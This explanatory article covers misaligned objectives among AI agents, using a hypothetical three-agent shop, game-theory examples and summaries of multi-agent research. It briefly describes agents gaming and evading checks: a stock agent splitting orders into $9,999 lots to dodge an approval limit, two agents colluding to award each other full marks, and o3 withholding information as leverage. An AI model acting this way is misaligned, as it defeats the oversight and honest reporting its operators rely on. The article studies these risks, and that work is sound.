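# Misaligned objectives among AI agents: how incentives for profit, efficiency and engagement turn cooperation into competition or collusion

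## What does it mean for agents in one system to have misaligned objectives?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. It plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. A multi-agent system contains several agents whose actions affect one another. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its goal. Agents in one system have misaligned objectives when one agent can succeed by its operator's measure without the group succeeding, and possibly at the group's expense.

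An imaginary online shop runs three agents. The profit agent sets prices and fees, and its score is what customers pay minus what the goods cost. The engagement agent arranges the site and its recommendations, and its score counts clicks and time spent. The efficiency agent runs the warehouse and picks the couriers, and its score is the cost per order. Each score looks worth improving.

Suppose all three agents become good at their jobs. The engagement agent finds that visitors click more when search results list quizzes and near-matches above the item they came for. The profit agent finds that a handling fee at checkout brings in more this week than it loses in abandoned baskets. The efficiency agent moves every parcel to the cheapest courier, which takes six days instead of two. A customer who used to buy a kettle in three minutes now spends fifteen, pays extra, waits six days, and buys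 the next one somewhere else. Each agent worked as intended, and each change improved the score of the agent that made it. Losing the customer eventually hurts all three scores, through a missing sale, missing clicks and warehouse rent spread over fewer orders, but each agent can respond only by optimizing the part of the shop it controls more aggressively.

Systems like this are still uncommon. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups for the Australian government. They found that, as of mid-2026, organisations ran many agents but rarely connected them deliberately. The exceptions were coding tools that hand sub-tasks to worker agents, and office assistants that interact through a shared document or calendar. The basic ideas therefore come mostly from theory and constructed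 examples, and the shop example illustrates a mechanism without showing how often it occurs.

### Two different problems

Most research on AI alignment is about whether a single agent does what its operator wants. An engagement agent that raised its score by generating fake clicks would fail that test. The shop's problem is separate and can remain even when every agent passes, though a shop can have both problems at once. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that even capable agents with very similar objectives, each aligned with the party it acts for, can together produce disastrous outcomes.

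They are easy to confuse because an agent's objective can differ from its metric. An objective is what an agent is trying to bring about, while a metric is what the operator measures to train, instruct or judge the agent, and is often an imperfect stand-in for what the operator wants. The shop wants interested customers who come back, but it cannot measure interest directly, so it counts clicks. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that ruthlessly optimising a metric that poorly tracks the organisation's goal may not improve actual outcomes, and that agents often cannot see the wider consequences of their local decisions.

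Better metrics only partly solve the problem. Even if the engagement agent's score measured customer interest perfectly, it would still leave out the warehouse. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as the case where maximising $R_i$, the reward of agent $i$, does not necessarily improve $W$, the welfare of the whole system. This can happen even when $R_i$ is a good measure of agent $i$'s own job.

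### One operator or several

The online shop wrote all three scores and can change them. When the agents belong to different organisations, nobody can change all of their scores. Reid and colleagues base their whole classification on this difference: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority.

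They introduce failures of clashing incentives only where several organisations take part, but one of their own examples involves a single organisation, which gives a team of agents a fixed daily pool of credits for a software service. No single agent has a reason to save credits, so the team exhausts the pool well before the reset and every task stalls, including the tasks of agents that used little. A firm running all its own agents can therefore still have this problem, though it has the power to fix it.

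The system's boundary can also change without a decision by the firm. If a customer starts shopping through their own AI agent, the shop's system now includes an agent that the shop does not govern.

### Scores, externalities and equilibrium

How an operator scores its agents largely settles whether their interests agree. An individual score counts only an agent's own results, as all three scores in the shop do. A shared score is one number for the whole group's result, given to every agent: the shop's total profit over a year, say. A relative score depends on doing better than the other agents, as when the shop keeps whichever agent improved its number most and retires the rest. Mixtures are possible. Hao and colleagues write an agent's payoff as

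$$u_i = \alpha_i v_i^{\text{self}} + (1-\alpha_i)\, v^{\text{col}},$$

where $v_i^{\text{self}}$ is its private payoff, $v^{\text{col}}$ is the team's payoff, and $\alpha_i$ runs from 0 (only the team counts) to 1 (only the agent's own result counts).

Agents given the same instruction can still have conflicting objectives. Hammond and colleagues distinguish symmetric objectives, as when two agents each want a prize that only one can win, from identical objectives, as when two teammates win or lose the prize together. For example, three copies of one model, each told to maximise clicks on its own section of a site, receive the same instruction but compete for the same visitors.

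An externality is an effect of one agent's action on others that its own score leaves out. For example, if the efficiency agent saves money by slowing delivery, the saving improves its own score, while the lost sales reduce the profit agent's. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. It is stable in that sense, but not necessarily good for the agents. In the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, both players would be better off if they both chose differently.

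### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma goes back to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game with its payoffs a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker later added the story, in which police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Testifying shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, but if both testify, both serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

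The same structure fits two of the shop's agents. Suppose both start with a score of 3. Adding a fee raises the profit agent's score by 1 but lowers the efficiency agent's by 2, because it drives orders away from a warehouse with fixed costs. Slow delivery raises the efficiency agent's score by 1 but lowers the profit agent's by 2. Each cell lists the profit agent's score first.

| | Efficiency agent keeps fast delivery | Efficiency agent switches to slow delivery |
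|---|---|---|
| **Profit agent leaves fees alone** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Profit agent adds a fee** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If delivery stays fast, the profit agent gets 4 by adding the fee and 3 by leaving it out. If delivery is slow, it gets 2 with the fee and 1 without. So it adds the fee either way, and by the same arithmetic the efficiency agent switches to slow delivery. They end at 2, 2, the only equilibrium in the table, though both would score higher at 3, 3. If the shop cares about the two scores equally, its total has fallen from 6 to 4. Any payoffs in the same order would also make the game a prisoner's dilemma. An agent scores highest when it exploits a restrained partner, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual aggression, and lowest when it is the only one to show restraint.

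Letting the agents talk does not by itself change this. The efficiency agent can promise fast delivery and then gain a point by breaking the promise. Repeating the game can change it, because an agent can then respond to a fee in one round with slow delivery in the next. Flood and Dresher's colleagues often cooperated over their hundred rounds. The table may also be a poor forecast, since it assumes that agents maximise their scores. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* raises the question of whether greed in a stylised prisoner's dilemma is good evidence of how an agent would behave in a complex negotiation over real resources.

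### From common interest to pure conflict

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes two extremes, and the case in the table falls between them. In a setting of pure common interest, such as one where agents share a score, whatever raises one agent's payoff raises the others' too. In a setting of pure conflict, whatever one agent gains another loses. Game theorists call the standard case zero-sum, and chess is the usual example. Everything between these extremes is a mixed-motive setting, where interests partly agree and partly conflict.

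Pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives at least one pair something to gain by working together, if only against the third. But an operator can create pure conflict where the work itself contains none, by ranking two agents against each other and rewarding only their rank. One agent can then gain only at the other's expense, however much they could have achieved for the shop together.

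### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether they were meant to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a common goal, while conflict is failure to cooperate because goals differ. Collusion is unwanted cooperation at the expense of customers, operators or others outside the group.

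Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with a driving simulation. They used one GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another fine-tuned on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Both models had the same goal of clearing the road. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. These models are now old, and exchanging a single message might have prevented the failures. Agents with the same goal have no reason to mislead each other, so one can announce a plan and the rest can follow it. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to become less common as models improve.

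They do not expect this of conflict, a term they use broadly for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could be made better for one agent without making it worse for another. The 2, 2 cell counts as conflict even though neither agent is hostile. The 4, 1 cell does not, because any change would lower the profit agent's score, although a shop that adds up the two scores would still prefer 3, 3. In conflict and collusion, the agents' objectives themselves favour outcomes people don't want, so more capable agents may make things worse. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the same distinction. It argues that communication standards and error handling can reduce miscoordination, but that under certain conditions agents will "inevitably gravitate" towards conflict or collusion if that maximises their utility, whatever their safety training. That is true of a perfect maximiser, but experiments are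 needed to determine how closely an agent built on a language model resembles one.

Failures can be hard to classify. *Risk Analysis Techniques* imagines a retailer whose forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro games consoles. The inventory agent orders enough stock to meet that demand, assuming prices stay the same, while the pricing agent responds to the same forecast by raising prices by 250%. Demand collapses just as the consoles arrive. This looks like conflict because the two agents have different objectives, but neither gained anything at the other's expense, and sharing their plans would probably have prevented the failure.

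Collusion looks different from the outside, because everything runs smoothly. If the shop had the profit and engagement agents grade each other's work, and both settled on giving full marks, they would be cooperating perfectly, but the shop would learn nothing from the grades.

### When competition is useful

The classic setting for collusion is a market, where, as Hammond and colleagues put it, efficiency comes from competition and not from cooperation. If the agents in the table set prices for two rival shops, and the aggressive move is a price cut, each gains by undercutting the other. Both end up at 2, 2, although both owners would prefer 3, 3. The customers, who aren't in the table, get cheaper kettles. If the agents agreed to return to 3, 3, that would be price-fixing. So a payoff table alone cannot show whether its worst cell is a failure, because that also depends on how the outcome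 affects people left out of the table.

When agents inside one firm work against each other, it is usually the firm that loses money. *Risk Analysis Techniques* gives a second retail example, in which one agent's target is to keep products in stock and another's is to keep cash from being tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders three months of buffer stock, and the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks every order critical, the cash agent requires the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its purchases into lots of $9,999. The firm loses its bulk discounts and swings between empty shelves and overstock, while both agents technically meet their targets. Unlike the console agents, these two can see what the other is doing, which makes the conflict worse. The example is hypothetical, and the view that rivalry inside a firm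 usually wastes its money is based here more on this kind of reasoning than on measurement.

A firm sometimes needs its agents to have different objectives. Hammond and colleagues point out that many schemes for supervising AI systems rely on the overseer having a different objective from the system it oversees. If the shop adds a fourth agent to audit the profit agent's fees, it should not reward the auditor for higher fees.

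## How does this differ from ordinary parallel work?

Running several agents at once does not by itself set them against each other. In ordinary parallel work, the agents share one goal, and each can finish its part without hearing from the others. Suppose the online shop wants 1,000 product descriptions translated into French and gives 100 to each of ten agents. The shop only has to combine ten files at the end, and if one agent does badly, the other 900 translations are unaffected.

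Few large tasks divide so neatly. Three questions help to show where parallel work stops.

One translator's success can't lower another's score, but it could if they were scored relative to each other, for example if the shop kept only the fastest translator.

Agents can delay each other when they draw on a shared resource or change the same objects. For example, ten translators might share one daily allowance of dictionary look-ups, or two agents might edit the same page.

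One difference is whether one agent's output becomes another's input. For example, if one agent writes a glossary that the others must follow, they have to wait for it, and a mistake in it can spread to all 1,000 descriptions.

These dependencies are easy to miss when dividing up a job. Lecture slides from UT Austin give examples from programming: two tasks that both settle the same undecided data format, a task that needs output from another task that nobody has designed yet, and several edits to one function that nobody owns.

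Agents have an incentive conflict when one agent's success can lower another's score, because this gives them a reason to work against each other. Shared objects and hand-offs by themselves only require agents to coordinate. Coordination takes time and tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes), even when all the agents have the same goal.

| Task in the shop | Can one agent's success lower another's score? | Shared resource or objects? | Does output become input? | Main problem |
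|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents translate separate product descriptions | No | No | No | Very little |
| Ten agents rebuild the checkout page and share one score for whether it works | No | Yes | Yes | Coordination cost |
| Ten agents spend one advertising budget, each scored on its own product's sales | Yes | Yes | No | Incentive conflict |

The two problems often occur together because agents commonly hurt one another through a resource they share. If the advertising agents shared a score, they would have a reason to leave money for whichever product needed it most, but they would still have to work out which product that was.

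### Searching for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments on different sides of this boundary. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt, and all could post on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic used a simpler method in which agents searched different sections of code without contact with each other.

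Using the Mythos Preview model, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The coordinating agents also used more tokens, 27 million against 6.5 million, so per million tokens they found about three times as many flaws (9.9 against 3.2).

The search areas differed too. Anthropic told the independent agents to look in each project's core code, while the coordinating agents could look anywhere and found roughly half their flaws outside the core. The coordinating agents found about 5 core flaws per million tokens, a rate Anthropic calls comparable to that of the independent agents. By rough calculation, the coordinating agents' rate is still somewhat higher, even though their token count includes searches outside the core, but that gap could easily be chance if each method had only one run.

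The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so the coordinating agents missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Anthropic considers the methods complementary. The independent agents searched where they were told, while the coordinating agents searched where they expected flaws to be easiest to find, built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw.

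This is still close to parallel work, since one agent missing a flaw doesn't stop another from finding it. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that an agent can find a flaw without help if the flaw lies entirely within the code it scans. He expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where one agent can tell another what kind of flaw to look for and a group can do more before the defenders respond.

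Different scoring could have turned the same search into a contest. The arbiter accepted only new flaws, so if Anthropic had scored each agent on the accepted flaws it found, each discovery would have left one fewer for the others, and a useful forum post would have helped a rival.

### Building a game together

In Anthropic's other experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. The game's parts depended on each other. The code for a fight, for example, has to define characters and weapons the same way their own code does.

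Agents proposed changes through pull requests, which become part of the shared code only when someone merges them. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the fraction merged fell steeply as the groups grew. In groups of 80, the Sonnet agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running newer models merged most of their pull requests.

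Anthropic also measured how much code the agents shared. If an agent wrote a fraction $s_f$ of file $f$, other agents wrote $1-s_f$. The agent's sharing score averages the second fraction over all files, giving more weight to files where the agent wrote more:

$$\text{sharing} = \frac{\sum_f s_f(1-s_f)}{\sum_f s_f}.$$

An agent that wrote every line of its files scores 0, and one that wrote a tenth of each file it touched scores 0.9.

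This measure helps to explain the newer models' high merge rates. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes by rarely working on the same files, which in effect turned the job back into parallel work. Human programmers do this too, and it is often sensible, but someone still has to make the parts fit together. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high sharing.

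None of the games were good, and neither number measures game quality. The games didn't run at human speed, were very hard to learn, and had interfaces that were impossible to understand. A high merge rate here is evidence of fewer collisions, but not of a better product.

Giving the agents an organisation chart made little difference. Anthropic told some groups simply to form teams, gave others a list of teams such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing, and put others under a single agent acting as chief executive. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) found larger effects in more than 25,000 task runs. Agents that took turns in a fixed order but chose their own roles did 14% better than centrally directed agents and 44% better than agents with full autonomy. This may be because agents that take turns can see what their colleagues have just changed, which they can't learn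 from a job title.

Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together collided despite their common goal, each creating a separate line of work named "mvp-game-loop". By contrast, one agent's success could block another's when Anthropic gave agents incompatible instructions for migrating one program, or made them compete for places in a job queue.

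### What a common goal leaves unsolved

Economists have a theory of coordination among people who want the same thing. Marschak (1955) began it in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* by studying "a particularly simple form of organization", which he called a team. In a later book, he and Roy Radner defined a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests" (quoted in Levenson, 2011, *The Economic Analysis of Teams*). Radner (2018) adds that the members control different decisions and may have different information. The theory concerns who should know what, and how each member should act on that knowledge.

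In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) imagined a team's members as computers that an engineer had programmed to maximise the output of the whole system, but that had limited capacity to communicate. That is close to a group of AI agents with a shared score. In their model, several enterprises need a scarce resource. Each knows its own production conditions, and only a resource manager knows the total supply.

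They compared four arrangements. In the first, nobody communicates. In the second, the resource manager announces a price and each enterprise replies with the amount it would demand. In the third, the manager announces the supply and the enterprises send full reports of their conditions. In the fourth, communication is complete, so everyone knows everything. The single exchange of prices and demands did as well as full reports to the manager. It did worse than complete communication, but the percentage loss shrank towards zero as the number of enterprises grew. The exact result depends on a particular mathematical form for production, but it shows that a team can sometimes do nearly as well with a few well-chosen messages as with complete communication.

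But the messages must be honest. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) considers an organisation whose managers each try to maximise their own unit's payoff. A manager may then gain by sending false information to the centre, for instance by exaggerating how much of a resource the unit needs. A team in Marschak and Radner's sense doesn't have this problem. An incentive conflict can therefore also make coordination harder, because messages become unreliable.

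Team theory suggests a way to separate the two losses. Let $W^{\text{full}}$ be the best result the agents could achieve if they all knew everything and could communicate for free. Let $W^{\text{team}}$ be the best they could do with a common goal but with their real limits on information and communication, and let $W^{\text{actual}}$ be what they achieve under their present scores. Then

$$W^{\text{full}}-W^{\text{actual}}=\underbrace{(W^{\text{full}}-W^{\text{team}})}_{\text{coordination cost}}+\underbrace{(W^{\text{team}}-W^{\text{actual}})}_{\text{incentive loss}}.$$

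In the shop's prisoner's dilemma, both agents can see the whole table, and a shared score would lead them to the outcome where each gets 3. The coordination cost is therefore zero, and the fall in their total from 6 to 4 is entirely an incentive loss. The game-building agents all had the same goal, so their clashes count as coordination cost. The formula assumes that agents make the best use of what they know, so in practice the gap also includes mistakes.

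Among human workers, a mismatch between the work and the rewards can reduce performance. Levenson describes a study of Xerox service technicians, who did better when individual work earned individual rewards, or team work earned group rewards, than when the two were mixed.

### When do more agents help?

Even a team with no conflict of interest may do worse than one agent working alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations and six benchmarks, keeping the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same. The teams did 0.3% worse on average, but the gap varied greatly from task to task.

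In financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. One agent could study news and regulation, another could read company filings and a third could assess the effect on operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent could make an object in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team with a coordinator gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the third job was needed. The team used tokens on messages that it could have used on the task.

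The teams took 58% to 515% more turns than a single agent, depending on how they communicated. Using a team also tended to stop improving results once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks alone. Of the researchers' findings, the link between a strong single agent and a smaller benefit from teamwork held up best under stricter statistical checks.

The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they also make teams look worse than they might in practice. Each team member had only part of the computing available to a single agent, and the average trial allowed 4,800 tokens for reasoning. An operator willing to pay for more computing might see smaller losses. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind those available in late 2026.

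In several experiments, performance rose with the number of agents and then fell. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups running the Qwen2.5-72B model answered 61% of abstract algebra questions correctly with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The pattern appeared even when the length of the model's input was held fixed, which suggests that coordination caused the decline, not an overlong input. Kim and colleagues tested up to nine agents and found that performance peaked at seven for one model. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* found no improvement beyond 64 agents. These numbers come from different tasks and ways of working, so none is a general limit.

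Tokens per agent can be a misleading guide to the best number of agents. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest at around eight. But total tokens, which the operator pays for, kept rising as they added agents, and this part of the study didn't measure the quality of the applications. They also point out that $n$ agents have $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, so going from 8 agents to 32 raises the number of possible links from 28 to 496.

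Extra agents can add little even when they don't need to communicate. If ten copies of one model answer the same question and tend to make the same mistakes, their answers may be worth only two or three independent opinions. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) provides a way to estimate the number of independent opinions from a small pilot, and to predict whether that number will keep growing or level off as the operator adds agents.

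In coding, how well agents work together varies with the task. *CooperBench* (2026) tested pairs of agents building separate features that might conflict. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 25% of the time, around 50% lower than when one agent built both features. Yet Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes 16 agents producing a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel. A compiler is easier to check than a game, because a test can show whether a program compiles correctly but not whether a game is fun.

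Agents can also settle some clashes without discussion. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) studied teams whose members had to divide up a set of goals. Seven models produced 8,511 clashes, nearly all over who should take which goal. Five of the models agreed in the first round more than 90% of the time. Letting the models decide, instead of using a fixed rule based on the agents' numbering, cut failed trials from 37 to 9.

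### When a shared instruction is not a shared objective

Coordination cost and incentive conflict are harder to separate if agents don't adopt the goal they are given. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this with groups of ten agents, all running the same model and all told to maximise the group's revenue. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. Sending information was free and had no effect on the sender's revenue. The best policy was to ask for whatever information was needed, send what others asked for, and submit finished tasks. A program following it completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

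Groups running Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that number, o3-mini reached 50% and o3 reached 17%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could handle its own tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite weakness. It reached 86% when it only had to answer requests, but 26% when it had to make them and submit the tasks.

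The reasoning that o3 wrote before acting also supports this. Although no rule of the game rewarded bargaining, o3 explicitly discussed withholding information or using it as leverage in about 39% of these passages. In one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It gave truthful answers to 95% of requests in the ordinary game, but its performance fell from 50% to 17% when the system made the requests. Automating the requests may have changed its behaviour, perhaps by sending it too many messages, so this method doesn't always distinguish unwillingness from inability.

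When senders earned a bonus worth 10% of a task's value for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled, though it still reached only about half of the maximum. The bonus should have made much less difference if coordination had been o3's only difficulty. All eight models in the experiment date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but an operator who gives every agent the same instruction still has to check whether they follow it.

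## When do different metrics make agents harm each other?

Agents can harm each other only when there is an externality, meaning that one agent can raise its own score at another's expense. Different metrics alone do not create one. If the online shop scored five of its translators on speed and five on accuracy, none of them could lower another's score. Where an externality exists, agents can conflict even if their metrics are identical.

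### Three agents and one customer

Suppose the shop's three agents can all send messages to the same customer. The profit agent sends discount offers, the engagement agent sends invitations to browse, and the efficiency agent sends requests to combine orders into one delivery. They send $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ messages a week, which are averages and so can be fractions. The total is $N = n_1+n_2+n_3$. The more messages arrive, the less attention each one gets, so each is worth $12-N$ to the agent that sent it. Agent $i$ therefore scores

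$$u_i = n_i(12-N).$$

If the other two agents send a total of $M$ messages, agent $i$ scores $n_i(12-M-n_i)$, which is highest at $n_i=(12-M)/2$. All three agents choose their best number only when each sends 3. The other two then send 6, and half of $12-6$ is 3. The customer gets 9 messages, each worth 3, so every agent scores 9 and the total is 27.

The agents could all score higher by sending fewer messages. The total value, $N(12-N)$, reaches its maximum of 36 at $N=6$. If they share those messages equally, each sends 2 and scores 12. But an agent can then raise its own score by sending more.

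| Messages sent | Value of each message | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 12, 12, 12 | 36 |
| 4, 2, 2 | 4 | 16, 8, 8 | 32 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9, 9, 9 | 27 |

An agent that moves from 2 messages to 4 raises its score from 12 to 16, while the other two lose 4 points each and then have reason to send more as well. If the agents revise their numbers one at a time, they approach 3 messages each. If they all respond at once to last week's numbers, as copies of one model might, they can do even worse. Starting from 2 each, all three move to 4, which makes every message worthless, and then all return to 2. Their combined score alternates between 36 and 0, averaging 18.

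A small increase in $n_i$ adds $12-N$ per extra message, but it also lowers the value of every message already being sent. Per extra message, the sender loses $n_i$ this way and the other agents lose $N-n_i$, which is the externality. An agent scored individually counts only its own loss, so it keeps adding messages after the group has started to lose. A single agent running all the messages would bear the whole loss and stop at 6 messages. With ten agents, each would bear only a tenth of it, and the total value would fall to about 12.

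### What if the agents don't share the customer's attention?

Suppose each agent has its own customer, so that its score is $n(12-n)$. Each agent sends 6 messages and scores 36, whatever the others do. Their total of 108 is the best the group can achieve. The metrics differ as much as before, but the agents no longer conflict unless the shop adds a relative score. The total is higher than 36 mainly because the agents now have three customers' attention to use.

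Most real cases probably lie between these two. Let $c$ measure how much one agent's messages use up the attention available to a second agent, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as the second agent's own messages do). Agent $i$'s score becomes $n_i(12-n_i-cM)$.

| Overlap $c$ | Each sends under individual scores | Total | Each sends at the joint best | Total | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
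| 0 | 6 | 108 | 6 | 108 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 48 | 3 | 54 | 11% |
| 1 | 3 | 27 | 2 | 36 | 25% |

The loss depends on the overlap, which a shop could estimate by pausing one agent's messages to a random group of customers and checking whether the other agents' scores rise.

### Two assumptions in the model

The model measures all three metrics in the same unit. A real shop would have to convert dollars, clicks and cost per order to a common unit before adding them up.

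Some of the results hold even without exchange rates between the metrics. Multiplying an agent's score by a positive number doesn't change its best choice, so the agents still send 3 messages each. Each agent would still prefer that they all send 2, because its score would be 12 instead of 9, and rescaling doesn't change which is higher. But the totals and the shop's best plan do depend on the exchange rates. If the shop valued a point of profit twice as much as a point on the other metrics, its best plan would be for the profit agent to send all 6 messages and the others none.

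The model also assumes that agents maximise their own scores. Its payoffs have the same form as Cournot competition, a standard economic model of firms that choose how much to produce. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied this game and a related one in which agents bid for shares of a resource, mainly using Gemini Pro. Agents told to consider only the current round settled at the equilibrium. When two agents in the bidding game were told that everyone would gain if all bid less, and were advised to match low bids and punish high ones, they moved close to the best joint outcome. Larger groups given the same prompt did so only when agents could see each other's individual bids, not just the total.

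So whether the shop's agents would send 9 messages or 6 may depend on their instructions and on what they can see. In these simulations, the prompt stated the payoff formula, which a shop's agents would rarely know.

### Identical metrics can conflict too

Suppose one agent supplies kettles, another sells them to customers, and both maximise profit. At a price of $p$, customers buy $12-p$ kettles. The supplier first sets a wholesale price $w$, which the seller pays for each kettle, and neither agent has any other costs. The seller then earns $(p-w)(12-p)$, which is highest at $p=(12+w)/2$.

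The supplying agent can work this out in advance. It will sell $(12-w)/2$ kettles and earn $w(12-w)/2$, which is highest at $w=6$. The selling agent then charges 9 and sells 3 kettles. The supplying agent earns 18 and the selling agent 9, for a total of 27. A single decision-maker would charge 6, sell 6 kettles and earn 36.

Each agent's markup reduces the other's sales. If the selling agent cut its price from 9 to 8, its own profit would fall by 1, but the supplying agent's would rise by 6. Economists call this problem double marginalization. *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (2025) explains that it arises when firms at two stages both have market power and set their markups independently. If competition forced the supplying agent to sell at cost, which is zero here, the selling agent would charge 6 and the loss would disappear. Customers also lose from double marginalization, because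 they pay more and buy less. Coordination between the agents would therefore benefit customers, unlike price-fixing.

The agents could also negotiate the quantity and the payment together. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language-model buyers and sellers, where only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the greatest possible joint gain, before losses from delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and the delay lost them 21% to 34% of the possible gain. The size of that loss depends on how impatient the simulation assumes the parties are. Bargaining may therefore avoid most of the loss from separate pricing but still waste much of the benefit through delay.

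Agents with identical metrics can harm each other outside pricing too. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained agents by trial and error in a simulated orchard where every agent earned 1 point per apple. Apples grew back faster when more remained in a patch, but a patch picked bare never recovered. An agent got the full benefit of each apple it picked, while slower regrowth hurt all the agents. All five training runs kept the orchard productive with two to four agents, but with five to seven, the agents stripped it and all ended up worse off. The agents were small neural networks, not language models.

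### Measuring the conflict

Willis and colleagues measure a conflict by how much of their rewards agents would have to share to remove it. Each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest $s$ at which every agent prefers to cooperate. A level of 1 means there is no conflict, and the lower the level, the more the agents must share before they all prefer to cooperate.

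In the shop's prisoner's dilemma, two restrained agents still get 3 each after sharing. An agent that exploits a restrained partner gets $4s+(1-s)=1+3s$ instead of 4, so restraint is better when $s$ is below 2/3. The threshold is the same if the partner isn't restrained, so the self-interest level is 2/3.

*SocialJax* (2025), a set of simulated environments for training agents, used a similar test and found that every environment needed some reward sharing. The environments are social dilemmas by design, so this result doesn't show how common such conflicts are. Sharing rewards could also be a remedy, but here it only measures how far apart the agents' incentives are.

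Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure the probability that two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals, weighted by how much each agent cares about its goal. One of their examples has a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. For groceries, the paper assigns every pair a 0.1 chance of conflict. For household goods, where the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, it assigns 0.9 to the customer and the recommender, 0.5 to the customer and the retailer, and 0.3 to the retailer and the recommender. The weighted scores are 0.09 for groceries, 0.42 for household goods and 0.26 overall.

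The same agents can therefore be well aligned on one task and badly aligned on another. But the researchers chose the chances of conflict, and everything else follows from those choices. Applying the measure to the three messaging agents would first require knowing whether they share a customer's attention.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models people, called principals, who each delegate all decisions to one agent. The agents may fail to cooperate with each other (a cooperation failure), or an agent may fail to do what its principal wants (a control failure). Either can result from poor alignment or a lack of capability.

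In the paper's main example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 points for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront road, but it loses 3 points to congestion if both take the autobahn, or 2 if both take the beachfront road. The passengers have different preferences.

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Cars' scores | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
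| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

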